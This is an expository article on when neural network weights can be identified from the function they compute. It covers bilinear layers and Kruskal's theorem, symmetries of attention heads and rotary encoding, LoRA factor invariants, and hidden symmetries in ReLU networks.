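Neurons with nearly parallel outgoing vectors are identifiable in theory but hard to identify in practice. Suppose the neurons x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ have outgoing vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.001). Replacing them with (x₁ + x₃)x₂ and x₃(x₄ − x₂) leaves the first output unchanged and subtracts only 0.001x₂x₃ from the second. A small error in the measured function could therefore lead to very different neurons.

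### General conditions for uniqueness

For squaring neurons, the best-known condition comes from Kruskal's theorem on splitting a three-way array into a sum of products a × b × c. The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest number k such that every k of them are linearly independent. For example, the list (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) has Kruskal rank 2, and any list with two parallel vectors has Kruskal rank 1. As Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, state the theorem, a sum of h products is the only one with h or fewer terms if

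2h ≤ k_a + k_b + k_c − 2

where the three k's are the Kruskal ranks of the vectors a, b and c. A squaring neuron contributes d × w × w to the interaction tensor, so the condition becomes 2h ≤ k_d + 2k_w − 2. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz's proof, like the argument for two outputs above, examines which mixtures have matrices of low rank.

With one output, k_d is 1 and the condition always fails for two or more neurons. In general, uniqueness requires that none of the three lists contain parallel vectors, according to *Kruskal's theorem* (2009). But Rhodes (2009) says in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* that the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary, so a layer that fails it may still have a unique set of neurons.

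The freedom to rotate neurons in a layer with a single output is special to quadratic functions. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) uses Kruskal's theorem to study neurons that raise a weighted sum to a power. Its identifiability condition never covers a single output when the power is 2. When the power is 3, almost all weights are identifiable from one output if the layer has at least two neurons and no more neurons than inputs.

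Kruskal's theorem doesn't directly cover bilinear neurons whose two incoming vectors differ. After symmetrisation, such a neuron contributes two products, d × l × r and d × r × l, which share the outgoing vector d. The list of outgoing vectors therefore contains d twice, so its Kruskal rank is 1. We can treat the neuron as a single block made of d and a rank-2 matrix. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor into multilinear rank-(1, Lᵣ, Lᵣ) terms* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) lists conditions under which such blocks are unique.

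The table shows the results of these theorems for a layer with n inputs and h ≥ 2 neurons. The results for bilinear neurons assume that l and r are not parallel.

| Neurons | Outgoing vectors | Incoming vectors | Largest h covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | No two parallel | All independent | n |
| Squaring | All independent | Every h/2 + 1 (rounded up) independent | 2n − 2 |
| Bilinear | No two parallel | All 2h independent | n/2 |
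| Bilinear | All independent | Those of every h/2 + 1 neurons (rounded up) independent | n − 2, for even n |

Two outputs can be enough if the condition is that no two outgoing vectors are parallel, but outgoing vectors can be independent only if there are at least h outputs. The example with outputs x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ just meets the condition in the third row because its four incoming vectors are independent.

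These four conditions don't cover layers of the shape that language models use. The bilinear layers in Pearce and colleagues' smallest language model have 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 neurons. With four times as many neurons as inputs, these layers meet none of the conditions, so the conditions can't justify treating their individual neurons as identifiable. A simple count doesn't rule out uniqueness, though, because each layer's interaction tensor has about 67 million independent entries, far more than the layer's 3.1 million weights.

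A further complication is that a layer with fewer neurons can sometimes come arbitrarily close to the same function. To produce the outputs x₁² and x₁x₂ exactly, a layer needs three squaring neurons. Two neurons, x₁² and (x₁ + εx₂)², can approximate them, because

((x₁ + εx₂)² − x₁²)/(2ε) = x₁x₂ + εx₂²/2

As ε shrinks, the error goes to zero while the outgoing weights grow without limit. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz prove that this can't happen when Kruskal's condition holds, even if the −2 in that condition is replaced with −1.

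### Eigenvectors of trained bilinear layers

Pearce and colleagues trained small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For each class, they computed the eigenvectors of the corresponding output's interaction matrix. In a model that recognises handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, two of the top positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two matched the bottom segment. Negative eigenvectors matched features of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right.

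In another test, the researchers trained a classifier on a task where they already knew the answer, which was to detect whether an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The interaction matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target picture. This confirms that the method can recover a mechanism from the weights without any data. However, this is the easiest case, because a single square (w·x)² determines w up to sign, so no rotation gives a different description.

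Pearce and colleagues examined an output feature in a language model trained on children's stories. The feature is active on words such as "not" and makes positive words more likely to follow. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The feature's interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The two corresponding terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activity, rising to 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

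They describe the circuit as an AND gate, because the strong interactions are between features for negation and features for negative sentiment, and neither kind activates the output alone. The two eigenvector terms form a difference of squares, so they equal a single product (l·x)(r·x), and the eigenvalues imply that l and r are nearly perpendicular. This product is unique up to the order and scale of its factors. If one factor measures negation and the other sentiment, the AND gate is easier to see in the product than in the eigenvectors, each of which combines both.

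Across three language models, a single eigenvector's term had an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activity on inputs where the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. But these results depend on the choice of output directions. Pearce and colleagues trained two sparse autoencoders for the same layer, one for 16 times as long as the other. The average correlation with two eigenvectors was 0.59 for the longer-trained autoencoder and 0.17 for the other, although their reconstruction errors were nearly the same.

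Eigenvectors are also harder to use in deeper networks, where the inputs to later layers are not pixels. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, trained a three-layer bilinear network to read house numbers. They could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to recognisable digits because the earlier layers were almost linear.

### Agreement between training runs

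Pearce and colleagues also compared the eigenvectors of digit classifiers from five training runs. For models of the same size, the top eigenvectors had average cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, and the similarity was generally higher for larger models. They conclude that the models learn consistent patterns.

This agreement shows that the functions have a similar dominant part, but it is not evidence that the runs learned the same neurons. The eigenvectors depend only on the interaction matrix, and therefore only on the function. Two networks that compute the same score for a digit have the same top eigenvector (up to sign, and provided its eigenvalue isn't repeated), even if one contains perpendicular detectors and the other overlapping ones.

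The similarity is also weaker than it may look, since cosines of 0.8 and 0.9 correspond to angles of about 37 and 26 degrees. If a digit's score depended on only one eigenvector, the cosine similarity between two runs' interaction matrices would be the square of the eigenvectors' cosine, or 0.64 to 0.81.

Comparing eigenvectors in order of importance can also understate agreement between training runs. The functions 1.01x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + 1.01x₂² are almost identical, but their top eigenvectors are perpendicular. When two eigenvalues are close, a small change in the interaction matrix can rotate or reorder the eigenvectors, so a low cosine similarity doesn't show that the runs learned different functions. Comparing the interaction matrices directly avoids this problem.

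Similar eigenvectors can appear even in layers of different types. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) trained gated layers with a nonlinear function on one factor and computed their eigenvectors as if they were bilinear. Over five runs, the most important eigenvectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those of bilinear layers. Since the two kinds of layer compute different types of function, much of this similarity probably comes from the images and the task. High similarity between two bilinear runs could have the same cause.

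*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, which varies the rule for choosing axes. The researchers trained bilinear autoencoders on the internal activity of language models. Each autoencoder learns a list of quadratic features and uses them to reconstruct all products of two input entries. The reconstruction depends on the features only through a matrix of the form WᵀW, so rotating the features among themselves preserves it, as with squaring neurons. Other training constraints therefore have to select the individual features. When the researchers varied these constraints, the autoencoders recovered the same subspace of the input but learned different features within it.

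## Changes of basis in attention heads and between layers

In a bilinear layer with one output, neurons can mix without changing the function because only the sum of their products matters. The coordinates inside an attention head can mix for the same reason, and so can the coordinates of the vectors that layers pass to each other.

### The two products of an attention head

An attention head updates each token of a text with information from other tokens. Each token enters as a row vector x with D entries. From x, the head computes a query xW_Q, a key xW_K and a value xW_V, each a shorter vector with d entries. The head scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Softmax turns each token's scores into proportions, which the head uses to take a weighted average of the values. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps this average back to a vector with D entries.

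The score of x and y is xW_Q W_Kᵀyᵀ, up to a constant, and y contributes yW_V W_O times its proportion. The function therefore depends on the weights only through the products A = W_Q W_Kᵀ and B = W_V W_O. For any invertible d × d matrix g, replacing W_Q with W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K with W_K gᵀ preserves A, because g⁻¹ and g cancel. Similarly, for any invertible d × d matrix h, replacing W_V with W_V h⁻¹ and W_O with hW_O preserves B.

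François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, allow only rotations and reflections of the queries and keys, arguing that other matrices would change the dot products. This is true only if the same matrix acts on both. Doubling every key and halving every query also preserves the dot products, so the restriction is unnecessary.

If all matrices have rank d, the two products separate orbits. Suppose W_Q W_Kᵀ = W_Q′W_K′ᵀ. The columns of W_Q and of W_Q′ both span the column space of this product, so W_Q′ = W_Q g⁻¹ for some invertible g. Substituting gives W_Q W_Kᵀ = W_Q g⁻¹W_K′ᵀ. The columns of W_Q are linearly independent, so we can cancel W_Q to get W_K′ = W_K gᵀ. The same argument works for W_V and W_O. Unlike with path products of ReLU neurons, we don't have to add sign information to these products, because g can reverse signs.

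The argument fails for matrices of lower rank. If U and V are nonzero, the pairs (U, 0), (0, V) and (0, 0) all have product zero, but they lie in three different orbits because an invertible g cannot turn a nonzero matrix into zero. As in the half-axis problem, no continuous invariant separates these orbits. When used as query and key weights, all three pairs make every attention score zero, so the head averages all values equally. More generally, pairs with the same product give heads with the same function.

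### All symmetries of an attention layer

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads also leaves its function unchanged. Suppose d is at most D, every A and B has rank d, and no two heads in a layer have the same A. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that two such layers compute the same function on sequences of every length exactly when we can turn one into the other by reordering heads and changing bases.

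The proof uses the fact that if heads with different A's have outputs that add up to zero on every input, each B must be zero. To compare two layers with the same function, we subtract one from the other, which gives a layer that always outputs zero. We then merge heads with equal A's by adding their B's, and each merged B must be zero. Since no single head has B = 0, each head of the first layer must share its A with a head of the second, and their B's must be equal. The rank argument above then gives the changes of basis.

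*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) proves a more general version of the no-cancellation result. Multiplying out the softmax denominators turns the output into a sum of terms qeᵖ, where p and q are polynomials in the entries of the tokens. Terms whose exponents differ by more than a constant cannot cancel, just as no polynomial multiple of eˣ equals e²ˣ everywhere. Terms with the same exponent, up to an added constant, must therefore sum to zero separately. A counting argument then shows that every B is zero.

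The condition that the A's differ is necessary because two heads with equal A's use the same proportions, so only the sum of their B's matters. They act like one head whose values have 2d entries, and any invertible 2d × 2d matrix can mix those entries. Heads with nearly equal A's are identifiable only in theory, like bilinear neurons with nearly parallel outgoing vectors.

*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proves a similar theorem for generic weights in a family of architectures that includes GPT-2, BERT, LLaMA and Qwen. Its companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026), finds that the quotient is a manifold on a generic set of weights, where only the identity symmetry leaves a weight setting unchanged and the half-axis problem does not arise.

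The theorem of Tran, Vo and colleagues assumes that the layer can receive any sequence, but normalisation inside a transformer often restricts the inputs. For example, if the entries of every token sum to zero, adding the same vector to every row of W_Q changes A but leaves every score the same.

### Rotary position encoding

The head described so far has no information about the order of the tokens. The original transformer supplied this information through sinusoidal encoding, which adds a position-dependent vector to each token. Tran, Bui and colleagues point out that this leaves the symmetries unchanged, because shifting the set of all possible inputs by fixed vectors gives the same set.

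Rotary encoding, which many current language models use, changes the head itself. It splits the entries of each query and key into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point in the plane. At position n, it rotates the i-th pair by the angle nφᵢ, where φᵢ is the frequency of that pair. A dot product depends only on the difference between two rotations, so the score of tokens x and y at distance n is

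xW_Q Rₙ W_Kᵀyᵀ

where Rₙ rotates each pair by nφᵢ. Now g⁻¹ and g have Rₙ between them, and they cancel only if g commutes with Rₙ for every n. Such a g cannot mix pairs with different frequencies. Within a pair, it can only rotate and scale, which amounts to multiplying by a nonzero complex number.

Tran, Bui and colleagues prove that, under conditions like those for ordinary heads, the query-key group is reduced to one nonzero complex number per frequency. For d = 64, the group shrinks from 4,096 dimensions to 64. The value-output group stays the same. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that rotates a model's weights so that they are easier to store at low precision, uses the value-output rotations but omits the query-key ones because those have too few parameters to help much.

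The product A no longer separates orbits. For example, when D = d = 2 and the frequency is one radian, one head can have W_Q and W_K both equal to the identity matrix, while another has W_Q = diag(2, 1) and W_K = diag(1/2, 1). A is the identity in both heads, but for x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1) at distance n, the first head gives the score −sin n and the second gives −2 sin n.

To find invariants that do separate the orbits, let a and b be the two columns of W_Q that belong to one frequency φ, and let c and e be the matching columns of W_K. Multiplying out the rotation gives this frequency's share of the matrix W_Q Rₙ W_Kᵀ:

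cos(nφ) P + sin(nφ) S, with P = acᵀ + beᵀ and S = bcᵀ − aeᵀ

The frequencies are all different and lie between 0 and π, so these cosines and sines are linearly independent as functions of n. The matrices at d consecutive distances therefore determine P and S for every frequency. The old product A is only the sum of the P's. In the example, both heads have the same P, but S has off-diagonal entries −1 and 1 in the first head and −2 and 1/2 in the second.

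We can see that P and S are enough by combining the columns into complex vectors q = a + ib and k = c + ie. Then

P + iS = q k̄ᵀ

where the bar reverses the sign of i. This is a rank-one matrix, like the array of a single bilinear neuron. If it is nonzero, it determines q and k up to replacing q with zq and k with k/z̄ for some nonzero complex z, which is exactly the remaining symmetry. For queries and keys, P and S therefore separate all orbits in which q and k are nonzero at every frequency. This is a weaker condition than the full rank that Tran, Bui and colleagues assume.

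They also argue that a smaller symmetry group lets the same number of weights express more functions, and that this helps explain why rotary encoding is popular. The dimension count is consistent with the first claim but doesn't show that the additional functions are useful for language.

### Shared keys and values

Many models save memory through grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. A change of basis in the shared keys then requires a compensating change in every query matrix of the group, so there is only one g per group. For example, a layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups has 8 independent query-key changes of basis. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) describes this reduction for rotations. For heads without rotary encoding, Nguyen and Montúfar prove that such changes, together with the corresponding ones for values and outputs,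 account for all equivalent weights near a given full-rank setting with distinct A's.

The products still separate the orbits of these changes of basis at full rank. One query head's product with the shared keys determines g, and the other heads' products then force the same g on their query weights. With rotary encoding as well, the change of basis in each group reduces to one complex number per frequency. Rescaling is the simplest case. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that multiplying all the queries in a group by a factor and dividing the shared keys by the same factor preserves the scores before and after the rotary rotation.

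### Changes of basis between layers

When one bilinear layer feeds directly into another, no nonlinear function separates the first layer's outgoing weights D₁ from the second layer's incoming weights L₂ and R₂. For any invertible matrix U, we can therefore replace D₁ with UD₁, L₂ with L₂U⁻¹ and R₂ with R₂U⁻¹ without changing the second layer's output.

For example, suppose the first layer outputs y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂², and the second computes y₁y₂. In an equivalent network, the first layer outputs z₁ = (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁² − x₂²)/√2, and the second computes (z₁² − z₂²)/2. Both networks compute x₁²x₂², but their layers have different interaction tensors. The change of basis U is orthogonal here, so, as in the previous section, it preserves the second layer's eigenvalues, 1/2 and −1/2. If U also doubled the intermediate values, the eigenvalues would become 1/8 and −1/8. A researcher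 who compares the networks layer by layer could therefore count one mechanism as two.

The products L₂D₁ and R₂D₁ avoid this error because U cancels in both. The two products separate the orbits of U whenever D₁ and the matrix formed by stacking L₂ on top of R₂ have full rank, by the same argument as for attention heads.

In a transformer, all layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so a change of basis has to involve the whole model. If every stream vector x becomes xU, each matrix W that takes input from the stream becomes U⁻¹W, and each matrix W that adds to the stream becomes WU. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) explains that the initial encoding of the tokens and the final decoding can absorb the change.

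Normalisation limits the choice of U. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length, so U has to preserve lengths. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, but we can merge these factors into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, and most rotations don't preserve the mean. For example, LayerNorm turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1). If we rotate (3, 4) to (5, 0) before applying LayerNorm, we get (1, −1), but if we apply the same rotation after LayerNorm, we get (0.2, 1.4).

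Tran, Bui and colleagues therefore note that the rotation symmetry holds strictly only for RMSNorm, and that LayerNorm models have to be rewritten first. This is possible because subtracting the mean is linear, so we can build it into the weights that add to the stream. François and Ravera also list biases and the nonlinear functions of feedforward layers as obstacles, but these break the symmetry only if the weights stay fixed. If the weights change too, the rotation cancels before it reaches the hidden neurons, and biases added to the stream can rotate with it.

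Rotating the stream changes A to U⁻¹A(U⁻¹)ᵀ, so A alone can't show whether heads in two separately trained models match. If both models use the same vocabulary, it provides a common reference. Let E be the matrix whose rows are the stream vectors of the vocabulary's tokens at the start of the model. The rotation changes E to EU, so EAEᵀ stays the same. EAEᵀ contains the scores the head would give every pair of tokens if it received these vectors directly.

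### What fixes a basis

A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately fixes a basis. ReLU commutes with permutations and positive rescalings but not with rotations, so individual ReLU neurons are usually identifiable. For the same reason, when *GaugeQuant* rotates the hidden neurons of a feedforward layer, the weights cannot fully absorb the rotation. Softmax does not fix a basis inside a head because it acts on scores, not on the entries of queries or values.

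| Vectors | Remaining freedom | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden ReLU neurons | Reordering and positive rescaling | Single neurons, up to order and scale |
| Queries and keys, no position encoding | Any invertible matrix | Dot products of queries with keys |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | One complex number per frequency | The pair of entries for each frequency |
| Values in a head | Any invertible matrix | Each value's contribution after W_O |
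| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections | Lengths and angles |

A claim that the fifth entry of a head's value vector detects plurals thus applies to only one of many equivalent weight settings. Another setting could spread the same information over all d entries. Even the angle between two value vectors is arbitrary, because g can make perpendicular vectors almost parallel. In the residual stream, angles are meaningful, although single coordinates are still arbitrary. A direction found there remains valid if it rotates with the weights.

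Training can still favour particular coordinates. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* finds that no standard optimiser is equivariant to these changes of basis, so equivalent starting weights can lead to different trained functions, as with rescaled neurons. Adam, a common optimiser, scales the step for each weight separately, so its path depends on the choice of axes. Some coordinates of a trained stream may therefore stand out because of how the model was trained, even though its function alone doesn't single them out.

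### Low-rank fine-tuning weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters trained when fine-tuning a large model. It leaves an n × m weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices U and V with r columns each, so that the new weights are W + UVᵀ. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. As in an attention head, replacing U with UR and V with V(R⁻¹)ᵀ preserves the update UVᵀ for any invertible r × r matrix R.

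The product UVᵀ separates orbits when U and V have full rank. LoRA usually breaks this condition at the start of training by setting one factor to zero and the other to random numbers. These starting points all have a product of zero, so they leave the model unchanged, but most of them lie in different orbits.

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, tested which description of U and V works best for predicting what a fine-tuned model does. They trained neural networks on five kinds of input:

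- The raw entries of U and V.
- The entries after rotating U and V to match a fixed template as closely as possible. This is a canonical form for rotations but not for all invertible R.
- The singular values of UVᵀ, which measure how strongly the update stretches its inputs. They are invariant but don't separate orbits, since replacing U with −U reverses the update and leaves them unchanged.
- All entries of UVᵀ.
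- The smaller product (ΦU)(ΨV)ᵀ, where training chooses the matrices Φ and Ψ. This design is called GL-net.

The table shows three of their tests on fine-tuned image generators. The first task is to predict how well a model's images match their prompts, as measured by an automatic score. The second is to predict which of ten image classes were in the fine-tuning data, and the third is to predict how many classes there were.

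| Input | Error in predicted image score | Accuracy, which classes | Accuracy, number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw entries | 0.988 | 49.6% | 20.9% |
| Rotated to a template | 0.175 | 87.8% | 35.2% |
| Singular values | 0.148 | 65.6% | 73.1% |
| All of UVᵀ | 0.169 | 88.9% | 31.6% |
| GL-net | 0.111 | 90.4% | 46.8% |

Raw entries contain all the information in the other inputs, but on the first test they did no better than guessing. The network would have had to learn from a few thousand examples that very different entries can describe the same update. Singular values did much worse than UVᵀ at identifying the classes, so separation mattered there, but they were by far the best at predicting the number of classes. A smaller, non-separating invariant can therefore make a particular property easier to learn, even though a separating one keeps the necessary information.

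Putterman and colleagues found similar results when they used the weights of 2,000 fine-tuned versions of a language model with 1.5 billion weights to predict each version's accuracy on science questions. Raw entries explained 11% of the variance in accuracy, while singular values, UVᵀ and GL-net each explained at least 98%. Predicting which data sources a version had been trained on was much harder, and the best method, UVᵀ, reached 62.5% accuracy.

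UVᵀ has the same shape for every r, so it can be used to compare updates of different ranks. When trained on rank-4 updates, GL-net and networks using UVᵀ mostly kept their accuracy on ranks up to 32 but did worse on rank 1. For the largest models, computing all of UVᵀ exhausted the available memory. GL-net avoids this by reducing the product to about 32 × 32 entries. In the 4,096 × 4,096 example, the rank-8 updates form a 65,472-dimensional set, so these 1,024 numbers are far too few to separate them all, but Φ and Ψ can be trained to keep the differences that matter for the task.

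## Equal functions that the known symmetries do not connect

Invariants that separate every orbit can still differ between two networks that compute the same function, because a fibre may contain several orbits. The earlier examples involved idle or duplicate neurons, but hidden symmetries also occur in networks where every neuron contributes something different.

### Two networks with three hidden neurons

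Ramakrishnan gives the following pair:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

On the input (3, 2), the neurons of f compute 3, 0 and 0, so the output is 3 − 6 = −3. The neurons of g compute 0, 4 and 3, so the output is 7 − 10 = −3.

The networks agree on every input because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Each neuron of g is a neuron of f with its incoming weights and bias reversed. Subtracting the neurons of g from those of f therefore leaves the sum of f's three weighted sums:

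(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) = −4

The output biases, −6 and −10, make up for this difference.

No reordering or positive rescaling turns f into g. The neuron that receives both inputs has positive incoming weights in f and negative ones in g, and a positive factor can't change a sign. Every separating set of invariants therefore distinguishes f from g. The output bias alone is enough, since neither reordering nor rescaling affects it. This exception differs from the one in the first section, where two neurons switched on and off along the same line, because the three neurons of f switch along three different lines.

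Other quantities are the same for both networks. Each ReLU neuron folds the function along the line where its weighted sum is zero. Both networks fold along x₁ + x₂ = 2, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −1, where their slopes change by √2, 1 and 1 respectively. Both equal −6 inside the triangle between these lines. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) represents a network with one hidden layer by a list of its folds, its slope changes and the function's formula in one region. This list determines the function, so it separates different functions, whereas path products and normalised weights separate orbits.

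### How rare the exceptions are in one hidden layer

Ramakrishnan's density theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. According to the theorem, every weight setting has others arbitrarily close to it whose fibre is diffeomorphic to the group of reorderings and positive rescalings. "Diffeomorphic" means that a smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse links the fibre to the group.

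The proof shows that, outside the solutions of certain polynomial equations, the fibre is exactly one orbit and only the identity leaves the weights unchanged. The exceptions therefore form a set of lower dimension. This is stronger than showing that the result holds on a dense set, because a dense set can still miss most of a space, as the rational numbers do on the real line.

For a network with one output, three conditions together rule out hidden symmetries:

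- Every outgoing weight is nonzero.
- No two neurons have parallel vectors of incoming weights and bias.
- If we multiply each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight, no selection of the resulting vectors adds up to zero, even after we reverse some of them.

The network f meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because (1, 1) + (−1, 0) + (0, −1) = (0, 0). Ramakrishnan also proves that reversing neurons in this way is the only kind of hidden symmetry that remains after we remove idle neurons, merge neurons that are positive multiples of each other, and move constant neurons into the output bias.

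Exact exceptions are rare, but near-exceptions matter for approximate comparisons. If we change the incoming weights (1, 1) in f to (1.01, 1) and make the opposite change in g, the outputs differ by 0.01x₁. For x₁ between −1 and 1, that difference is at most 0.01, but the weights are still as far apart as before.

Training can also lead towards these exceptions. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on colour photographs, some of them with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that satisfies the same identity. Many neurons in the first layer had a partner with reversed weights, especially when the network's task was to reproduce its input. Such a pair can pass on its weighted sum unchanged, which is useful for copying an image. These pairs also create hidden symmetries. For example, two pairs that pass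 x₁ and x₂ to the same output compute x₁ + x₂, and so does a single pair that reads x₁ + x₂ directly.

### More hidden layers

With two or more hidden layers, hidden symmetries are no longer confined to a set of lower dimension. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which they arise:

- A neuron never switches on, so small changes to its weights have no effect.
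- Two neurons in consecutive layers are never on at the same time, so the weight between them doesn't matter.
- A later neuron is off wherever an earlier neuron's fold would show, which erases the fold from the function.
- The values that reach a neuron all lie in a lower-dimensional flat set, so the neuron's weights can change in directions that this set doesn't use.

All four can survive small changes to the weights, unlike the exact cancellation between f and g.

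To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues measured the functional dimension of randomly initialised networks. This is the number of independent ways that small weight changes can alter the function. As with independent path products, the maximum is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. To measure it, they computed how the output responds to each weight at many random inputs and took the rank of the resulting matrix. The table shows how many of 5,000 networks of each shape reached the maximum. Each network had one output and as many inputs as neurons in each hidden layer.

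| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries therefore seem to become more common with depth and less common with width. But when the researchers widened only the hidden layers and kept 5 inputs, the share of networks at the maximum fell slightly. They suggest that greater depth makes neurons more likely to stay off or erase earlier folds, while more inputs make the folds of neighbouring layers more likely to cross.

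Functional dimension is an imperfect measure of hidden symmetry. A finite sample of inputs can miss a change to the weights that affects the function, so some networks measured below the maximum may have it. The measure also detects only continuous changes to the weights that leave the function the same. Small changes to the weights of f can't reach g, so a network can have the maximum functional dimension and still compute the same function as networks in another orbit.

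The same pair shows an error in the paper's theory. Grigsby and colleagues use a lemma in their proof that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. Ramakrishnan shows that f satisfies the lemma's conditions but violates its conclusion. He says the conditions can guarantee at most that no other orbit with the same function lies nearby, and he only conjectures that they guarantee this. For one hidden layer, his density theorem implies Grigsby and colleagues' result without the lemma.

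### A complete description for bottleneck networks

Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe all generic fibres of a class of networks with two hidden layers, which they call three-layer because they count the output layer. The first hidden layer must be a bottleneck, with no more neurons than there are inputs. For generic weights, this layer can then output any list of nonnegative numbers, so whether a neuron in the second layer ever switches depends only on the signs of its incoming weights and bias.

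If the first layer has at least two neurons, generic weights are identifiable unless one of three sign patterns occurs:

- **Always off.** A neuron in the second layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. Its weights can change freely as long as it stays off.
- **Always on.** A neuron in the second layer has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It just passes on its weighted sum, so part of its bias can move into the output bias.
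- **Hidden fold.** Every neuron in the second layer has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all other incoming weights and biases in the second layer are negative.

Several neurons that are always on can also mix with each other, as in a linear network, as long as their incoming weights and biases stay nonnegative. If there are r such neurons, and r is less than both the number of first-layer neurons and the number of outputs, the family of equivalent settings has r² dimensions, not counting rescaling. If r equals the number of first-layer neurons and is at most the number of outputs, these neurons can also compensate for reversing any other neurons in their layer, as the output bias does for f and g.

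A small example of a hidden fold is

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

The outer neuron switches on only when x₁ is greater than 1, so the function never shows that the first inner neuron folds at x₁ = 0. We can move this fold without changing the function:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + t) − ReLU(x₂) − 1 − t), for any t ≥ −1

When the second layer has only one neuron, reversing other first-layer neurons gives further versions, such as

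ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1)

The original network, the shifted one with t = 3 and the reversed one all output 1 on the input (4, 2). A first layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sign patterns, each with its own continuous family of shifts. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that these changes, together with reordering and rescaling, account for all generic weight settings that compute the same function.

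Identifiability depends only on signs. If positive and negative signs are equally likely, which need not hold after training, between 84% and 92% of weight settings are identifiable for two hidden layers of 5 neurons, and between 99.0% and 99.5% for two hidden layers of 10. By comparison, only 25% of Grigsby and colleagues' networks with three hidden layers of 5 neurons reached the maximum functional dimension.

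The description also gives a polynomial-time test of whether two generic bottleneck networks compute the same function:

1. Remove second-layer neurons that are always off, and use the signs to check for a hidden fold.
2. Match the visible folds of the two first layers. If this fails, the functions differ.
3. If there is no hidden fold, treat the rest of each network as a network with one hidden layer and nonnegative inputs. Compare the folds, the slope changes and the formula in one region.
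4. If there is a hidden fold, use the orientations of the matched neurons to undo any reversals, then check whether a single shift t explains the remaining difference.

### Why checking adjacent layers is not enough

Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that the identifiability of a ReLU network cannot be established two layers at a time. They construct networks with three hidden layers in which each pair of adjacent layers is identifiable but the whole network is not.

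A chain of three neurons shows the idea:

y = ReLU(x), z = ReLU(1 − y), output = ReLU(5 − z)

The function from x to z determines the weights of the first two neurons up to rescaling. The function from y to the output does the same for the last two if y can be any number. In that case z can be arbitrarily large, and the last neuron switches off when z exceeds 5.

In the full chain, however, y is never negative, so z stays between 0 and 1 and the last neuron is always on. The chain therefore computes the same function as

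ReLU(4 + ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)))

On the input 0.5, both give 4.5. Rescaling can't connect them, because the last neuron's incoming weight is negative in one and positive in the other. The construction of Gegenfurtner and colleagues works the same way with wider layers. Negative weights and positive biases keep the second layer's outputs within bounds, and large biases then keep every third-layer neuron on.

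An argument that a deep ReLU network is identifiable therefore has to take into account which values actually reach each layer.

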